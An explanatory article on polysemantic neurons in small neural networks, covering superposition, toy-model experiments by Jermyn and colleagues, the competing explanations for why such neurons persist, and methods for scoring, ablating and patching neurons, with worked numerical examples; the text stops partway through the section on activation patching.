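# Reverse-engineering the polysemantic neurons that remain in small, otherwise interpretable neural networks

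## What is a polysemantic neuron?

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated properties of the input. Such neurons hinder mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what procedure a trained network carries out by studying its internal numbers. Training, rather than a programmer, produces this procedure. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps to lower the loss, a score of how wrong the outputs are. Reverse-engineering a network means recovering the procedure in a form that a person can follow and check.

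In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks in which almost every property of the input ended up with its own neuron. Those neurons are easy to interpret. The same networks also contained a small group of neurons that responded to most of the properties, which they called "residual polysemantic neurons". It is not obvious what these neurons do, since the networks had about twice as many neurons as properties to represent.

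### One neuron in numbers

A neuron takes in a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and then adds one more number, the bias b. If the total is positive, the neuron outputs it. If the total is negative, the neuron outputs zero. In symbols:

h = max(0, w·x + b)

Here w·x is the sum of the products, and ReLU ("rectified linear unit") replaces negative totals with zero. The output h is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero.

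A neuron with two inputs might have the weights 1 and −0.5. The input (0.8, 0.4) then gives a weighted sum of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the input (0.3, 0.2) gives 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. With a bias of zero, the neuron fires for both. With a bias of −0.5, the activations are 0.1 and 0, so the neuron fires only for the first input. A negative bias acts as a threshold, which is useful for filtering out weak signals.

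With a bias of +0.5, the two activations become 1.1 and 0.7, and the neuron outputs 0.5 even when every input is zero. As long as the weighted sum of the inputs stays above −0.5, the ReLU has no effect and the activation is a linear function of the inputs. Jermyn and colleagues found moderate negative biases on the neurons that responded to a single property and positive biases on the highly polysemantic ones.

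The neurons form a hidden layer, called "hidden" because it lies between the input and the output. Each neuron's activation passes through another set of weights to the next layer.

### Cat faces and car fronts

The modern discussion of polysemantic neurons draws heavily on research into the image classifier InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined its neurons one by one and found many with one clear meaning, such as a curve at a certain angle or the head of a dog. But neuron 4e:55 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

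Images made to activate neuron 4e:55 show no sign of a property shared by cats and cars that a person might have overlooked. A neuron for "sleekness", for example, should also respond to snakes and ferrets, according to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety. When researchers adjusted the pixels of an image until 4e:55 fired as strongly as possible, they got eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

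A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. A feature is a property of the input that helps the network do its task. Researchers have never agreed on an exact meaning for "feature", so the definitions that depend on it are also imprecise.

Whether a neuron has one meaning or several matters because the weights between monosemantic neurons make sense. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars. It has strong positive weights from window detectors at the top of its field of view and from wheel detectors at the bottom, so a reader can tell from the weights that the network detects cars as windows above wheels. Neurons connected in this way, together with the weights that let them carry out a computation, form a circuit.

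Suppose one neuron responds to five unrelated features and feeds another neuron that also responds to five. Olah and colleagues point out that the single weight between them, say 0.7, stands for 25 connections from feature to feature. Training may have produced that weight to connect one pair of features, with other neurons cancelling the 24 side effects, or the weight may equally be a compromise among six pairs. We can't tell which from the weight alone, and a layer can have a million such weights.

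### Superposition

Work on InceptionV1 also led to the first guess about where polysemantic neurons come from. In the layer after the clean car detector just described, the car feature seemed to spread across a number of neurons that mainly detected dogs, and Olah and colleagues found no clean car detector there. They called this superposition and proposed that it saves neurons, since later layers can still tell whether a car or a dog is present as long as the two do not appear in the same image.

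That was an interpretation of one circuit in one network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) left little doubt that superposition can occur, by demonstrating it in toy models, which are small networks trained on synthetic data whose structure the experimenter knows. Superposition here means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions.

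The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, and room to store only two numbers. The best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features is an equilateral triangle. Each feature gets an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store an input, the network multiplies each arrow by the strength of its feature and adds the results. To read a feature back, it multiplies each number in the stored pair by the matching number in that feature's arrow and adds the products. A ReLU then sets any negative result to zero.

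| Features present | Stored pair | Raw readings of A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 0.2 | (0.9, 0.17) | 0.9, −0.3, −0.6 | 0.9, 0, 0 |
| A, B and C at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The −0.5 readings in the first row are interference, the false signal that one active feature produces in the reading of another. This interference is harmless because it is negative and the ReLU removes it. All three features can therefore be recovered from two numbers when only one is active at a time. The readings become inaccurate when more than one feature is active. Two strong features each come back at half strength, a weak one next to a strong one vanishes, and all three at once cancel completely.

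Whether the arrangement helps therefore depends on how often features coincide. If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 0.7% of inputs. A network that gave A and B a dimension each and dropped C would make errors on the 5% of inputs that contain C. If each feature is present half the time, two or more coincide in half of all inputs, and the triangle loses its advantage. Features that are zero in most inputs are called sparse, and sparsity makes superposition worthwhile. The ReLU is just as necessary. Elhage and colleagues note that a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

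They also trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. With dense features, the network kept the two most important and ignored the other three. With sparse features of equal importance, it arranged all five as a regular pentagon. Neighboring arrows in a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength produces a false reading of about +0.31 in each of its neighbors. A ReLU alone does not remove this reading because it is positive. The trained networks used slightly negative biases to cut off small false readings, like the threshold in the single-neuron example, and larger weights to make up for what the biases subtracted from the true readings.

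Representing more features than there are dimensions causes less interference in a high-dimensional space than in a plane. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, and features in those directions interfere only slightly.

Neurons can share computation as well as storage. This is called computation in superposition, and it means that the network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons for. Elhage and colleagues tested it with the absolute value. Two ReLU neurons can compute this function exactly, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so 100 features would need 200 neurons. A network with 40 neurons still learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 40 features if the features were sparse enough. At intermediate sparsity, many neurons were devoted to one feature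 each, while others in the same layer were highly polysemantic.

It is tempting to treat "polysemantic" and "superposition" as two words for one thing. They are not. Take two features, A and B, with strengths between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, A + B)

h₂ = max(0, A − B + 1)

Both neurons respond to both features, but there are only as many features as neurons, and the next layer can recover each feature exactly, A as (h₁ + h₂ − 1)/2 and B as (h₁ − h₂ + 1)/2. For example, when A is 0.6 and B is 0.2, the activations are 0.8 and 1.4, and the formulas return 0.6 and 0.2. The second neuron's bias of +1 keeps its input to the ReLU from going negative, so the ReLU never changes it. These neurons are therefore polysemantic without superposition, which is one of several explanations for the polysemanticity observed in neurons.

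Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) disputes the standard reading of the InceptionV1 evidence, including the car circuit that Cammarata helped discover. It attributes the mixed neurons to flaws in the architecture and to weak tools.

### Firing, contribution and algorithm

Understanding a neuron can mean knowing what makes it fire, what its activation contributes to the output, or which algorithm it is part of. Knowing one of these does not guarantee knowing the next.

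Firing is the easiest to study, because one can show the network many inputs and note which of them activate the neuron. But a neuron can fire reliably for a concept that the rest of the network makes no use of. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) therefore proposes two separate tests for neurons in language models. The first checks whether a neuron activates on the text that an explanation picks out, and the second intervenes on the neuron to check whether it causally affects how the model handles the concept. The second test is needed because some neurons have little effect, whatever activates them. The networks of Jermyn and colleagues contain a group of such neurons, between the monosemantic and the highly polysemantic ones, whose weights are so small that they contribute little to the output.

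The usual way to measure a neuron's contribution is ablation, which means removing its effect and seeing what changes. In the pair of neurons above, again with A at 0.6 and B at 0.2, setting h₁ to zero turns the two outputs into 0.2 and −0.2. So the first neuron fires for both A and B, and both outputs depend on it, but this doesn't reveal that the pair stores a sum and a difference. Seeing that requires looking at the weights into and out of both neurons together.

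Jermyn and colleagues found the same gap in trained networks. In their more polysemantic models, they could list every feature that activated each neuron, and most of the polysemantic neurons fired for most features. They sorted the firing patterns, measured their similarity, held individual neurons at fixed values, and watched how the patterns changed when several features were present. They still could not tell what algorithm those neurons carried out, and could identify one only in the most monosemantic models.

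Reverse-engineering a neuron aims to recover the algorithm it implements. For the curve detectors of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues set all the weights by hand, using only their understanding of how curve detection worked, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the trained ones. That is a far stronger result than a collection of images with curves in them. Similarly, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) first traces what a neuron in a large language model computes within its circuits, and treats the resemblance among the texts that activate it as secondary.

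Small networks make this goal realistic, partly because there is so little to inspect. The pentagon network has ten weights and five biases. A typical network from Jermyn and colleagues has 64 inputs, 1,024 neurons and 512 outputs, or about 590,000 weights. That is too many to read one at a time, but few enough to show how every neuron responds to every feature in one picture. However, Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from models as simple as theirs.

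The other advantage of a toy model is that the experimenter knows the true features. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, and Tigges and colleagues observe that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one calls a single concept. A neuron that responds to ships and icebergs might represent two concepts, or only one, the Titanic. In the toy model that Jermyn and colleagues built, the features are the 512 numbers used to generate each input. Each number is nonzero one time in 64, so about eight are active in a typical input. The network's task was to recover these numbers, which gave it a reason to represent every one. Because the features are known, a neuron that fires for half of them is polysemantic on any definition.

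## Why do polysemantic neurons remain when there is room to spare?

A network with fewer neurons than features can represent all the features only if some share neurons. Jermyn and colleagues removed this constraint by training networks with twice as many neurons as features, but some were still mostly polysemantic. Others reached the same loss on the same kind of data with mostly monosemantic neurons.

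### The toy model

Each training example starts as the list f of N = 512 feature strengths described above, in which any nonzero strength is a random number between 0 and 1. A fixed matrix P of random numbers compresses the list into d = 64 numbers, and the network receives only those:

x = P·f

e = L₁·x + b

h = max(0, e)

y = L₂·h

The matrix L₁ computes a weighted sum of the 64 inputs for each of the k = 1,024 neurons, and b adds each neuron's bias. After the ReLU, L₂ combines the 1,024 activations into the output y. The outputs have no biases, so an output can be nonzero only if at least one neuron fires.

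The networks of Elhage and colleagues learned their compression during training, and the compressed numbers were the hidden layer. In this model, the input is compressed before it reaches the network, so the experimenters could add neurons without changing anything else. The 512 features always overlap in the 64-dimensional input, but each could still have its own neuron.

Jermyn and colleagues used this design for three tasks. The feature decoder has to recover the original list f from x, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors over all 512 features. The re-projector has to turn x into a different random compression of the same list, Q·f, which also has 64 numbers. For the absolute-value task, they subtracted one feature list from another, so that strengths can be negative, and compressed the difference. The network has to output the absolute value of each entry.

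### Equal loss, different neurons

On the decoder task, Jermyn and colleagues trained networks that differed only in learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. All ended with nearly the same loss, but at low learning rates a large share of the neurons were polysemantic. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The other four had neurons that responded mainly to them but missed the cutoff for counting as monosemantic, which required more than 99.9% of a neuron's total response to come from one feature.

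Memorization can't explain the equal losses, because every training batch consisted of newly generated examples. The networks had found different ways of doing the task equally well.

Training can be pictured as moving downhill on a landscape whose height is the loss. Jermyn and colleagues weakly favour the view that the different solutions lie in separate valleys. If a level path joined the valleys, training would probably keep drifting along it after the loss stopped falling, and the number of monosemantic neurons would keep changing. They saw little sign of this when all features were equally common. The number did keep rising when a few features were common and most were rare, but they suspect that training was still learning the rarest features, which barely affect the loss.

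### Steering training with the bias

The negative biases of the monosemantic neurons suggested a way to get monosemantic networks at any learning rate, which was to make all biases negative from the start. The method works as follows:

1. Training starts with all biases near −1. At this point the weighted sum that enters a neuron typically has a size of about √ε, where ε is the feature frequency. For ε = 1/64 that is 1/8, too small to overcome the bias, so no neuron fires.
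2. A ReLU is flat below zero, so small changes to a silent neuron's weights have no effect on the output, and training stalls. To get it moving, the experimenters apply weight decay to the biases alone, which shrinks each bias slightly towards zero at every step.
3. Eventually some neurons fire on some inputs. Ordinary learning takes over while the thresholds are still high.
4. The decay stops for the second half of training, so that the finished network is a minimum of the ordinary loss.

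This probably works because a neuron with a high threshold fires only for inputs that match its weights unusually well, so a single feature can dominate what it learns. If a neuron fires for half of all inputs, many features influence its weights at once.

With this method, Jermyn and colleagues got highly monosemantic decoders at every learning rate they tried, with no loss of accuracy. The biases' starting value mattered little as long as it was more negative than about −√ε. In that range, 30–50% of the 1,024 neurons became monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 monosemantic neurons per feature. The share dropped quickly when the biases started closer to zero. The speed of the decay was harder to get right. If the biases shrink too fast, they leave the useful range before the network has learned the features, and if they shrink too slowly, training takes very long.

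The more standard way to discourage neurons from firing is L1 regularization, which adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of all activations. The best network that Jermyn and colleagues trained with this penalty was about as monosemantic as the one with negative starting biases, but its loss on the task was slightly higher. Too strong a penalty made the decoder less accurate, while too weak a penalty left more polysemantic neurons. Unlike the penalty, the bias method doesn't change the loss function, only which minimum training reaches, so it also shows that a monosemantic solution was available without increasing the loss. The two methods can be combined.

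*Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues, 2022) offers a possible explanation for why high learning rates led to negative biases. In its task, each input is a list of d numbers in which one entry carries a positive or negative signal and the rest are noise, and the network has to report the sign of the signal. A good solution needs a negative bias to block the noise. For a simplified version of the training process, Ahn and colleagues proved that the bias stays near zero if the learning rate is below 8π/d² and becomes clearly negative above it. For d = 200, the boundary is about 0.0006. At high rates, the output weights swing back and forth during training while the bias falls.

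The link is only a conjecture, because the decoder is a different task with a different loss. *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) also found that the sparsity of learned features peaked near the learning rates that gave the best results on new data, so a higher rate does not always give a sparser solution.

### The other two tasks

The re-projector behaved much like the decoder. With negative starting biases, it ended up with roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature across a range of learning rates. This is a little surprising, because its 64 outputs are mixtures of features and the task never requires the model to output a feature by itself.

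The absolute-value task was harder. Jermyn and colleagues gave these networks 2,048 neurons, again about twice what an exact solution would need, since an absolute value takes two ReLU neurons. Here, the more monosemantic a network was, the lower its loss. Several networks stayed largely polysemantic even when their biases started at −1. Getting monosemantic networks also took a high learning rate or a slower decay. Jermyn and colleagues think the network needs more steps to learn this task, and that with fast decay the biases pass through the useful range too soon.

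### More neurons and more frequent features

Jermyn and colleagues varied the number of neurons in the decoder from 16 upwards. The loss fell with each increase until there were about as many neurons as features. After that, it barely fell, and adding neurons mostly increased the number of monosemantic ones.

They also compared networks that started with negative biases, which became more monosemantic, to networks that started with biases around zero. With 16 to 128 neurons, the two groups had the same loss. With 256 to 512 neurons, the more monosemantic group did slightly worse, and with more than 512 it did better. They tentatively concluded that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons. But sharing neurons between features gave only a small advantage. Even with fewer neurons than features, negative starting biases made a large fraction of the neurons monosemantic with little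 or no increase in loss.

Feature frequency had a larger effect. The number of monosemantic neurons peaked when each feature was present in about one input out of 32, which means 16 features were active at a time. It fell as features became more common, and almost no monosemantic neurons were left when about 128 features were active at once.

This decline is centered near Nε = d, where the average number of active features equals the number of inputs, here 64. One explanation comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists from a few measurements. Exact recovery requires the number of measurements, d, to be at least proportional to Nε·log(1/ε). When too many features are active for the 64 inputs to determine their strengths, the network can only estimate them, and a different procedure works better. Jermyn and colleagues saw a gradual change around the boundary,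 with the monosemantic neurons becoming fewer and weaker while the highly polysemantic ones became more numerous and stronger.

Adding neurons would not solve this problem, because the missing information never reaches the network. A network therefore has room to spare only if it has enough inputs for the features active at one time and enough neurons for all the features.

Monosemantic neurons also became scarcer when features were very rare, but this was largely a side effect of the method. Each feature appeared so seldom that the biases had decayed before the network learned most of the features. Slowing the decay restored many of the monosemantic neurons.

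### Scarcity, accident and usefulness

There are three main explanations for polysemantic neurons. Observing that a neuron responds to several features does not settle which one applies, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out in their survey of the field. But the explanations lead one to expect different results from experiments:

| Explanation | Effect of adding neurons | Effect of changing the starting weights or learning rate |
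|---|---|---|
| Scarce capacity | Polysemantic neurons disappear once every feature can have its own neuron | Small |
| Accidents of initialization | Polysemantic neurons become rarer, but slowly | Large |
| Usefulness to the task | Polysemantic neurons stay | Small |

**Scarce capacity.** Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the problem as one of dividing a budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

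Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the feature's arrow, and the sum runs over all features including i itself. A feature whose arrow is perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. In the triangle of features A, B and C described earlier, each arrow has a product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions, and no arrangement can exceed that total.

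A network's limited capacity is best allocated by putting each part where it lowers the loss the most. Scherlis and colleagues solved this allocation problem exactly for a small network that computes a weighted sum of squared features with fewer neurons than features. In their solution, the most important features each get a whole dimension, the least important get none, and those in between share dimensions.

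The number of features in between depends on their kurtosis κ, which is the average fourth power of a feature's strength after scaling it to mean 0 and variance 1. Sparse features have a high kurtosis. Features share dimensions when their importance lies between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ, where λ is the importance above which a feature gets a whole dimension. For example, a feature that is +8 or −8 in one input out of 64 and otherwise zero has a kurtosis of 64, so the sharing range runs from about 0.03λ to λ. If a feature is +2 or −2 in a quarter of inputs and otherwise zero, its kurtosis is 4 and the range shrinks to between 0.67λ and λ. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, the range is empty and no features share.

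The scarcity explanation fits the decoders that had fewer neurons than features. It explains why their loss kept falling as neurons were added, until there was one per feature, and why sharing neurons between features gave a slight advantage just below that point.

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) test this more directly in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*. They trained a network of eight neurons to detect whether all the inputs were on in any of eight groups of four. After an initial round of training, they split each neuron in two and divided its input weights between the halves, pruning elsewhere to keep the total number of nonzero weights the same. They then continued training. The unsplit network reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting at random raised this to 88.7%, and keeping each group's inputs together when splitting raised it to 99.4%. In further experiments, splitting also raised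 the features' capacities, as Scherlis and colleagues define them, and it helped less when the original network had more neurons.

A similar idea worked less well for Jermyn and colleagues. They tried to reduce the computation wide layers need by leaving out many of the connections at random from the start, but the loss rose so much that ordinary dense layers performed better for the same amount of computation. The difference in results may be partly due to the tasks. Each group in Kong and colleagues' experiment involves only four inputs, while each feature in the decoder is spread across all 64, so a neuron with missing connections loses part of every feature.

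A shortage of neurons cannot explain why a decoder with 1,024 neurons for 512 features is mostly polysemantic, especially since other networks of the same size reached the same loss without a mostly polysemantic decoder.

**Accidents of initialization.** Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that two features can end up sharing a neuron by chance. The weights start out random, so each feature has one hidden unit that happens to respond to it most strongly. Training amplifies that lead. Under pressure towards sparse activations, such as an L1 penalty, the weaker responses die out until a single unit represents the feature. If the same unit starts with the strongest response to two features, it can end up representing both.

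Sometimes the same unit has the largest weight for two features. The hidden units in this toy network have no ReLU, so a unit can store one feature as a positive number and the other as a negative number. A ReLU at the output then removes the false readings, which are negative, as in the triangle. Training therefore has no reason to move the two features to separate units, and the unit stays polysemantic.

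With n features and m units, a given pair of features has the same leading unit with probability 1/m, and the signs are opposite half the time. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of these accidental shared units is about n²/4m. For 256 features, that means 64 shared units in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096, and experiments matched the formula well. Extra width therefore helps only slowly, and a network with 256 features would need more than 16,000 units to bring the expected number below one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) finds a similar scale for a related kind of network. It proves that about n² neurons are enough for each of n features to start out, very probably, with a neuron focused on it alone.

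This also explains why the L1 penalty made the decoders more monosemantic but helps to create shared units here. The penalty pushes each feature towards a single unit, but it does not ensure that different features get different units.

One objection is that only one feature was active at a time in the toy network, so a shared unit never had to represent both of its features at once. In the decoder, about eight features are active together, so sharing would cause errors at least occasionally, and training would put some pressure on the network to undo it.

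*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera et al., 2026) tested networks with even more room. The inputs came from 25 clusters, each with its own rule for the correct output, and the network had 4,096 neurons. Only about 16% of the active ReLU neurons had weights that lined up with a single cluster. About two thirds of those got more than half of their activation energy (their average squared activation) from that cluster. With GELU, a smoother function, instead of ReLU, 78% of the active neurons lined up with one cluster, although only about 430 neurons remained active. Both versions had the same number of neurons available, so a shortage of neurons cannot explain the difference.

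Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved, for a simplified version of the task, that neurons with very small random starting weights each line up with one cluster early in training, and that a neuron's initial direction alone determines which one. This supports the idea that a neuron's random starting weights determine what it comes to represent. But most ReLU neurons in the experiments did not specialize, whereas every neuron does in the theorem, so something later in training or the experiments' larger starting weights must also matter.

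In the decoders of Jermyn and colleagues, polysemantic neurons clearly remain partly because of the path training takes, since changing the learning rate or the starting biases changed the neurons but not the loss. Chance collisions do not fit the details well, however, because they produce neurons that respond to only a few features, whereas the polysemantic neurons in the decoders typically fire for most of the 512 features.

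**Usefulness to the task.** A polysemantic neuron may also remain because it lowers the loss in a way that monosemantic neurons would not. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) studies sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite another network's activations as a small number of active units. It traces their polysemanticity to features that often occur together, whether or not they are correlated. Sharing a unit between such features helps keep errors low within a limited budget. This can't be the reason in the decoder, because its features are independent and any given pair occurs together in only one input out of 4,096.

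Even the cleanest networks contain a small group of highly polysemantic neurons, about as many as the input has dimensions. The same networks also contain barely used neurons with very small weights, so lack of room does not explain the polysemantic ones. Those in the decoder seem to be useful in some other way.

The regularity in the number of these neurons suggests that they are useful for the task, so chance is not a good explanation either. Jermyn and colleagues found exactly the same number of them at every learning rate they compared, and the number rose and fell with the number of input dimensions. The formula n²/4m gives 64 for 512 features and 1,024 neurons, which is very close to the number found, but this is a coincidence because the formula counts neurons that two features share, and these neurons respond to most features.

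## How are these neurons found and tested?

Counting the remaining polysemantic neurons requires a rule for which neurons count as polysemantic. Such a rule is fairly easy to apply in a toy model, because the experimenter can switch on one feature at a time and record how every neuron responds. Finding out what a polysemantic neuron contributes to the output is harder. The obvious experiment is to remove the neuron, but the result depends on what replaces it and which other neurons remain.

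### When the features are known

Jermyn and colleagues score a neuron by how much of its total response goes to a single feature. If hᵢ(Fⱼ) is the activation of neuron i when feature j has a strength of 1 and all other features are absent, the score is

rᵢ = maxⱼ hᵢ(Fⱼ) / (δ + Σⱼ max(0, hᵢ(Fⱼ)))

The numerator is the neuron's largest response to any one feature, and the denominator adds up its responses to all 512. The constant δ is 10⁻¹⁰ and only prevents division by zero when a neuron never fires. Some examples:

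| Responses of the neuron | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to one feature, 0 to the rest | 1 |
| 0.6 to one feature, 0.001 to another | 0.998 |
| 0.6 to one feature, 0.2 to each of two others | 0.6 |
| 0.3 to each of 300 features | 0.003 |

A neuron counts as monosemantic if its score is above 0.999, so even a response of 0.001 to another feature can disqualify it. The threshold is arbitrary, but a large group of neurons scores very close to 1 and would pass almost any threshold. For the absolute-value task, the score adds each neuron's responses to a feature at +1 and at −1, because some neurons fire only when the feature is negative.

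A low score does not always mean that a neuron is polysemantic. A neuron that doesn't fire for any feature when features are presented one at a time scores 0, below any neuron that responds to hundreds of them. Some decoders trained at the highest learning rate contained such neurons. These had large negative biases and rarely fired even when several features were present. The score also doesn't measure how much a neuron matters, so a neuron with tiny weights can score the same as one with large weights.

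The bias helps to tell these cases apart because it is clearly positive only in the polysemantic neurons. It is very negative in the unused neurons and close to zero in the neurons with tiny weights. Jermyn and colleagues counted exactly 65 neurons with positive biases in each 64-input decoder that started with negative biases. Counting only biases above 0.05, they found 33 such neurons for 32 inputs and 130 for 128 inputs.

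The sign of the bias is convenient because one can read it without running the network, but the pattern holds for these decoders and is not a general rule. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) treat large input weights combined with large *negative* biases as a sign of superposition in language models.

The single-feature responses for the whole network form a grid of 512 features by 1,024 neurons. Jermyn and colleagues sorted the neurons by score and the features by the neuron that responded to them most strongly. In the sorted grid, the monosemantic neurons form a thin line, with one active cell per neuron, while the polysemantic neurons form a band in which most cells are active. The grid only shows responses to one feature at a time, but a typical input contains about eight.

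### When the features are unknown

Without a list of features, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and check whether they fall into unrelated groups. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, automate this for the image classifier ResNet-50. For each neuron, they collect the 50 image patches that activate it most. They then use CLIP, a network that represents images and text in a common space, to turn each patch into a list of 512 numbers, and sort the patches into two to five clusters. Three scores describe the result:

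- **Separation** compares a patch's average distance a to the rest of its own cluster with its average distance b to the nearest other cluster, as (b − a)/max(a, b). Distances of 0.2 and 0.5 give 0.6.
- **Agreement with labels** measures how well the clusters match the categories of the images that the patches come from.
- **Distinctness** measures how much better the best text description fits a cluster than the second-best does, out of 1,602 descriptions.

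Any set of 50 patches will show some clustering by chance, so Gupta and Kumar compare each of the three scores with a null baseline, the scores they get after randomizing the data 20 times. They convert each difference into a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance, and multiply the three numbers to get the Polysemanticity Index. A neuron at chance level on all three scores gets 0.125, while one that is two standard deviations above chance on all three gets about 0.68.

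In the last stage of ResNet-50, a randomly chosen neuron had a higher index than a randomly chosen null result 98.7% of the time. However, the baseline for separation is flawed. Gupta and Kumar describe randomizing the patches by rotating all their lists of numbers together, which preserves the distances between patches, so the rotated data should contain the same clusters as the original. Their perfect result for separation alone is therefore hard to interpret. The baselines for the other two scores are more convincing, with figures of 93.4% for agreement with labels and 87.4% for distinctness.

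Gupta and Kumar also tested whether the clusters reflect what drives the neuron. For ten neurons with a high index, they replaced the most activating patch of an image with another patch. A patch from the same cluster raised the neuron's activation, while one from the neuron's other cluster lowered it. This is a little puzzling, since both clusters consist of patches that activate the neuron strongly. The index also depends on choices in the method. Using 40 patches instead of 50 produced a ranking of neurons that correlated with the original at only about 0.42, and distinctness scores from two text encoders correlated at about 0.21.

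Any method based on the strongest activations can miss what a neuron does the rest of the time. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that fires for many unrelated phrases. In a sample of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 would probably call the neuron monosemantic.

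A neuron can also be mistaken for polysemantic. One that fires for "bank" in texts about money and about rivers might combine two concepts, or it might just detect the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) tested this with pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. In all nine language models studied, the same word with different meanings activated more similar sets of neurons than different words with the same meaning.

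Ait Hou and Hwa applied standard polysemanticity scores to sentences with ambiguous words and found that about 57% of the input pairs that activated the flagged neurons shared a word. That figure applies only to such inputs. A cautious correction for shared words reclassified only 6.5–10.4% of the flagged neurons in the language model GPT-2.

### Removing one neuron

A network with one input x and two neurons is enough to show how hard it can be to measure what a neuron contributes:

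h₁ = max(0, x + 1)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − x)

y = ½h₁ − ½h₂

When x is between −1 and 1, neither ReLU has any effect, so the network outputs ½(x + 1) − ½(1 − x) = x, a copy of its input. For x = 0.4, the activations are 1.4 and 0.6, and the output is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Both neurons have positive biases, like the polysemantic neurons in the decoders.

To ablate h₂, one replaces its activation with another value. There are four common choices. The table shows what each does to the output, and the average squared error if x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1:

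| Ablation | Replacement for h₂ | Output | Error | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | (x + 1)/2 | 0.33 | What happens if the neuron never fires? |
| Mean | Its average, 1 | x/2 | 0.08 | What is lost if the neuron stops varying with the input? |
| Resample | Its activation for another random input, x′ | (x + x′)/2 | 0.17 | What happens if its activation is realistic but unrelated to the input? |
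| Optimal | The constant with the lowest loss, here 1 | x/2 | 0.08 | How well can the rest of the network do without this neuron's information? |

The same neuron appears four times as important under zero ablation as under mean ablation because zero is not a neutral value here. In the intact network, h₂ is zero only when x is 1 or more, so setting it to zero falsely signals to the output that x is 1. The output becomes (x + 1)/2, the average of the true input and 1. Mean ablation instead averages the true input with 0, and resample ablation averages it with a random input.

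Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the effect of a misleading replacement "spoofing". They propose optimal ablation to minimize spoofing. Any replacement that doesn't depend on the input deletes all of the neuron's information about the input, so any damage beyond the minimum for such replacements must come from the value chosen. In the example, deletion accounts for 0.08 of the error under zero ablation, and spoofing accounts for the other 0.25.

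Mean and optimal ablation are the same here because the output depends linearly on h₂ and the loss is the squared error. When nonlinear layers follow the neuron, the best constant usually differs from the mean. Li and Janson found this constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it step by step to reduce the loss, much like training a weight.

They measured how much this matters in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and Mary gave an apple to", where the next word should be "John". They ablated the model's attention heads, which move information between words, and its blocks of neurons, one at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage that the older methods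 measured therefore came from unnatural activations, not from the loss of information.

But as with the earlier pair that stored a sum and a difference, even the best ablation of h₂ does not show that the two neurons together copy the input.

### Patching from another input

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with that component's activation on a specific second input. This measures how much of the difference between the two outputs passes through that component, which is narrower than what ablation measures.

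Take x = 0.8 as the "clean" input and x = −0.4 as the "corrupted" one. The activations are 1.8 and 0.2 for the clean input, and 0.6 and 1.4 for the corrupted one. There are two ways to patch h₂:

- **Noising** runs the network on the clean input but uses the corrupted activation. The output falls from 0.8 to 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.
- **Denoising** runs it on the corrupted input but uses the clean activation. The output rises from −0.4 to 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

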